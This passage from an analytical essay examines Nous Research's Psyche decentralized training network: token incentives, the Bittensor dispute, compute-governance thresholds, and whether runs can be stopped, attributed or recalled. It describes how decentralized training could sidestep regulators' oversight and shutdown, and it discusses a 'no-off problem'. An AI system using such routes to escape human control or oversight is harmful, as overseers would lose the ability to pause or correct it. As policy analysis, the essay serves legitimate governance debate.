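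None of this requires Nous to have its own token, and it does not appear to have issued one. In April 2025 Malhotra said the company had not decided between a new token and Solana's existing currency. Paradigm's $50 million investment that month nevertheless set a "token valuation" of $1 billion for all the planned tokens together. The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (July 2026) still called the token "yet-to-launch". The article treated the $1.5 billion valuation as a sharp step up from $1 billion, but the two figures may not measure the same thing.

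Critics therefore direct the objection at token-funded AI networks in general. One complaint is that these networks reward whatever is easy to verify. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain with a token called TAO, and its scoring system tested whether each contribution reduced the model's prediction error on a small sample of text. Pre-training has nearly the same goal, so little was lost by rewarding contributions this way. The complaint is stronger for work that is harder to score, such as choosing good data or a new design.

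Contributors may also put payment ahead of the work. Covenant AI expected this, so its system gave a negative score to participants whose updates helped more on random text than on their assigned text, a sign of copying. It also scaled the updates so that none could dominate. The model's quality suggests these defenses were good enough.

Bittensor's record is worse on the charge that a token price rewards publicity. *The Bittensor Schism*, published by TAO Daily, an outlet that covers the network, credits the model with helping to drive a 90% rally in TAO. Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, a month after the paper. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending its token payments and applying pressure through token sales. Steeves denied this, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*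 (2026). TAO fell 15% within two hours, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, and TAO Daily says Dare had sold all his tokens. There is no sign that the price distorted the published results, which include tests where the model lost, but the network lost the team behind its best work in a dispute partly about tokens.

Quesnelle answers worries about incentives by saying that smart contracts assign the work and hold contributors to account. Psyche's contract does assign work, and it removes nodes that stop responding. Accountability is harder, because a contract can withhold payment for bad work only if someone can reliably detect it. Nous's method is to give several nodes the same text and compare their results, but results from honest nodes also differ slightly, and *Democratizing AI* concedes that a practical system is "still an open problem". Until Nous solves it,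 screening participants is the safer course. Paying them in Solana's currency, the other option Malhotra mentioned, would at least avoid a token whose price depends on Nous's announcements.

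## Whether decentralized training undermines safety governance

Compute governance means overseeing AI development by tracking or limiting the computing power used to train models. A company that screens participants in a training run knows who they are and can turn people away. Researchers in compute governance worry about networks where nobody can do either.

1. Governments can oversee advanced AI because large training runs are few, visible and owned by someone answerable. According to GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, such runs take tens of thousands of advanced chips, which nobody can buy or use inconspicuously. The legal study *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, so a law can use it to pick out the models that need closer scrutiny.

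2. Decentralized training takes these features away. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe networks that have no central choke point and admit new machines without anyone's approval. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in identifiable data centers "increasingly fragile".

3. So people could train dangerous models that nobody else can inspect, pause or recall. Kryś and colleagues warn of systems with "no obvious point of accountability or intervention".

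Some supporters accept much of this description. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which presents another decentralized method, notes that governments can use compute as a lever because it is concentrated and easy to detect. It then says, in favor of decentralized training, that it "attacks this bottleneck directly".

Epoch AI drew a more limited conclusion, that decentralized projects cap the size of the models that regulation can affect, but only where enforcement relies on training happening in large data centers. Epoch writes about the whole field, as do Kryś and colleagues, who mention Nous as one of its leading start-ups and take no position on whether decentralizing AI is good.

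### How far current runs are from the legal thresholds

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the European Union and California have both written compute thresholds into law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to run safety evaluations and adversarial tests. California's SB 53, which applies above 10²⁶ FLOP, requires transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million. A US executive order also required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP until President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

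Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to restrict AI training. Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed such an agreement in 2025. It would ban pre-training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch estimates that the largest decentralized runs used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The table shows how many times larger a run would have to be to reach each threshold, and how long that run would take on a network matching the peak speed of Folding@home, the volunteer protein-simulation project. That peak was 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP a day.

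| Rule | Line in FLOP | Multiple of a 6 × 10²³ run | Time at Folding@home's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed treaty, ban on pre-training | 10²⁴ | 1.7 | 5 days |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 17 | 48 days |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 167 | 476 days |

A volunteer network of that size could therefore pass the EU threshold in seven weeks and California's in almost 16 months. Kryś and colleagues caution that simulating proteins and training models are very different tasks, so these times give only a rough sense of scale.

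Consilience 40B, Nous's most ambitious planned model, would have used 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Nous had finished it. That is about half the EU's legal threshold and even further below California's, but nearly five times the limit in the proposed treaty. If decentralized runs had kept growing 20-fold a year, they would have crossed the EU threshold in about November 2026 and California's in the second half of 2027, but their growth seems to have been much slower.

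Staying below a compute threshold does not guarantee that future models will be harmless, because the thresholds are fixed while better algorithms and chips let developers do more with the same budget. For that reason, Epoch expects decentralized models to trail the frontier by less than their lack of compute suggests.

Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do by other means. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI lags far behind and society can build good defenses. The existing runs add very little marginal risk. The best model from them, Covenant-72B, roughly matches one that Meta gave away in 2023, and anyone with bad intentions can download something stronger.

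### Three meanings of "uncontrollable"

People who call decentralized AI uncontrollable may mean that no one can stop the training run, that no one is legally responsible for it, or that no one can recall the finished model's weights (its parameters) after release. These criticisms apply to Psyche to different degrees.

Nous can stop its own runs, at least in practice. Kryś and colleagues distinguish technical central control of a network, where a single server combines the updates, from organizational central control, where someone assigns the work and monitors the machines. Psyche lacks the technical kind because its nodes exchange updates directly, but it has had plenty of the organizational kind. Nous Research planned to admit only machines on an approved list to the test network. It also chose the training text for Consilience and the mixture for the models that followed.

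The clearest sign that Nous controlled the Consilience run was its response when the model's prediction error jumped several times. According to Galaxy Research, the research arm of a cryptocurrency investment firm, the team went back to the last healthy copy of the model and added a safeguard to the optimizer that skips suspicious updates. If the team could do that, it could surely also have ended the run.

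Nous Research nevertheless wrote that Psyche's later runs happen "with no human intermediary", which is true of the bookkeeping at most. The smart contract pauses a run when too few nodes remain or too few of them confirm each other's work, but danger does not trigger a pause. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains these automatic pauses but does not name any person or body with the authority to order one.

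A government could also intervene through the data centers that housed the nodes used to train Hermes 4.3, because the data centers' owners can be located and must obey courts. If enough nodes were taken offline, the run would pause.

All this would change if Nous opened Psyche to everyone, as it says it will. Nous would then have no list to remove anyone from, and a court would have to find many more owners, perhaps in many countries. Templar already works this way. In 2025, Galaxy Research singled it out as open to anyone, while the networks built by Nous, Prime Intellect and Pluralis required permission. Even on Templar, one participant combines the updates and publishes each new version of the model, though another could presumably take over. Kryś and colleagues found in July 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralized.

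Nous also controls only the runs it organizes. It has published Psyche's code, so others can train models with it without Nous's approval. Nous lets participants keep their training data private on their own servers, which would suit a hospital but would prevent an inspector from seeing the data a model was trained on.

Nous's own runs, however, are easy to observe. Anyone can follow them on a public dashboard and look up the transactions on Solana, and Nous names the text datasets it uses. Few closed companies reveal as much. The visibility part of the objection therefore does not apply to Nous as it operates now.

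The complaint that no one is responsible does not fit Hermes 4.3, because Nous Research, Inc., an ordinary company with known founders and investors, publishes it under its own name, and a regulator would know whom to contact. A model that hundreds of strangers trained and owned together would be a harder case, because the EU and California rules put duties on developers and it is unclear who the developer would be. Julian Gretzinger, who writes a newsletter on AI policy, similarly argues in *The Chip, Not the Code* that a jointly owned model still needs someone to answer for the harm it causes.

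The third complaint, that no one can recall the weights, is true of Hermes 4.3 and every other open-weight model, including centrally trained ones from Meta and Alibaba. A ban on decentralized training would therefore do little to solve this problem. Kryś and colleagues point out that governments keep some influence after a release, since running a large model for many users takes specialized processors in data centers. Governments have less influence over the models Nous favors, which are small enough to run on a home computer.

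Some decentralized methods might make weights harder to obtain. Pluralis splits its models so that no participant holds a complete set of weights. *Position Paper*, a study of the "no-off problem", argues that dividing models among independently owned machines would reduce the risk from frontier AI. This argument offers little support for Psyche, since each of its nodes holds the whole model and Nous releases the trained model for free anyway.

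### Leaks, secrecy and openness

In *Open Source AI Ethics*, an essay from before the November 2024 American election, Nous Research calls the idea that total secrecy makes AI safe "security theatre". It argues that closed systems leak because employees carry secrets to their next jobs and hackers break into well-protected institutions. American federal agencies reported 32,000 breaches in 2023, by Nous's count.

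The essay's examples from AI companies are less convincing. Hackers got into OpenAI's internal messages, and Anthropic had a data leak that it had to report to customers, but only the French company Mistral had a model leak. That one case shows that weights can leak, and a closed developer would be careless to assume they never will. But better security can make accidental leaks rarer, while a deliberate release always makes the model available to everyone.

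The leak argument also does not apply to the many parts of compute governance that do not require secrecy. The EU and California ask developers to test their models and report on them, which an open developer can do. Nous was answering people who want to outlaw open models, and the argument is stronger against them.

Nous's case for transparency is stronger. Outside researchers need the weights to test how a model behaves under attack, and without them, Nous says, safety research depends on the discretion of two or three corporations. Nous adds that Linux developers find and fix flaws more than 50% faster than companies with closed code. The comparison supports open inspection, but it doesn't hold for repairs, because most Linux users will want to install a corrected version, while someone misusing a model will keep the old one. Transparency also doesn't provide a way to stop a training run,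 so a regulator could watch every step of a dangerous one on Psyche's dashboard without being able to end it.

### Power and regulation

Quesnelle thinks a small elite controlling what billions of people see and hear is a bigger threat than a rogue superintelligence, according to an AI-generated summary of his interview by TWiT. He also considers the AI race unstoppable, according to Real Vision. In its essay, Nous asked readers on the left how they would feel about Trump controlling powerful AI and its licensing, and readers on the right how they would feel about Kamala Harris deciding what counts as truth, bias and misinformation.

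This is the best reply, because it identifies a harm that compute governance itself could cause. An authority able to halt any large training run would have enormous power, and voters cannot know who will control that authority next. Kryś and colleagues accept that spreading AI more widely could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power.

They doubt, however, that it would weaken the largest companies. Nous set out to challenge these companies, but its research could strengthen them. The companies can adopt any useful method as soon as someone publishes it, and training across several sites would let them use more electricity than one site can supply. Google and OpenAI have already trained models across multiple data centers.

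Nous also warns of regulatory capture, in which industry leaders shape the rules to keep competitors out, and says that regulators are beginning to demand licenses for building AI. As Rahman describes them, the EU and California laws require tests and reports but spare small developers, so for now their thresholds burden the incumbents and not Nous. The proposed treaty would have forbidden training Consilience as planned, but it would also have stopped Nous's larger rivals from training new frontier models.

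The danger of capture would grow if decentralized training succeeded. If capable models appeared below the compute thresholds, legislators would probably lower the thresholds, and the rules would reach developers who cannot afford a compliance department. Some people see this as a reason to drop thresholds altogether. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepts them as a temporary way to get a few large companies talking to the government, but not as a basis for rules that impose costs on developers.

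Regulators could not undo the research even if they stopped Nous. Google DeepMind published DiLoCo in 2023, and DeMo's code has been public since 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports the internet scholar Milton Mueller's broader view that AI is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control over the world's networked computers, which he considers unrealistic at best. Quesnelle has similarly said that no one can lock up matrix multiplication.

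But anyone who knows how to do low-communication training still needs the chips to run it. Kryś and colleagues stress that the method changes how developers can arrange their processors without reducing how many they need, and they expect export controls on chips to remain useful. Nous's experience supports this view, since it had the method and still could not finish Consilience.

### Who sets a model's values

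Quesnelle also objects to the way large companies align their models, that is, train them to behave as intended. He says these companies claim to be neutral while building in their own opinions and restrictions. Nous Research calls its models "neutrally aligned", meaning that users decide the models' values and personality, mainly through written instructions. The company reports that Hermes 4.3 beat all popular models on RefusalBench, a test of how readily a model helps with requests that other models refuse.

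Letting users set a model's values is a real improvement for a novelist whose villain needs a convincing threat, but it also removes a safeguard, because users can set bad values. Nous replies that tools are neutral and that dangerous information is already in books and on the internet. It wrote that language models will no more create bioterrorists than celebrity cookbooks have created Michelin-star chefs. That argument may have been fair when models could do little more than repeat their training data, but it is a weaker defense of models that can help someone plan and correct mistakes.

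Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) adds the argument that the leading companies share a very similar worldview, so AI agents built on their models might "fail in a correlated way". If millions of people rely on agents with the same blind spot, the same mistake is repeated millions of times. A wider range of models would limit the damage.

The model that Nous released with this warning fits awkwardly with its promise of neutrality, because the company chose the model's values before anyone used it. Nous made Arete-27B by further training a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, to "reinforce Western values", and measured the change with 803 prompts in seven categories. It published the weights, the test and the training data, so users who disagree with its choices can examine and change them. They need an open model to do this, but it doesn't matter whether the original developer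 trained it in one place or many.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

The researchers most worried about large hidden training runs are fairly optimistic that regulators would notice them. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the largest data centers are currently easy to track because of their size. Rahman warns that tracking by size would not help against smaller sites and recommends protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips, examining company accounts and requiring owners of smaller clusters to register. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that such measures together make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep a large operation secret. But most of these measures do not exist yet, and the conclusion assumes an international agreement that no government has signed.

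Evidence could also show how much a freely available model helps someone who wants to do harm, and whether low-communication training benefits small developers more than large ones. Nous's position becomes much easier to defend if the help is slight and small developers benefit more, while the critics' position becomes much easier to defend if decentralized networks reach the scale at which models are dangerous.

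Other disagreements are about values, so more evidence would not settle them. Two people could agree on how likely widespread access to AI is to cause a catastrophe, and how likely concentrated control is to lead to tyranny, yet disagree about which risk to take. They could also agree on exactly what Hermes will do for its users but disagree about whether a company should have refused to provide it. Nous advertises Psyche as "censorship-resistant", and the critics accept that claim, which implies that governments could not shut the network down even for good reasons.
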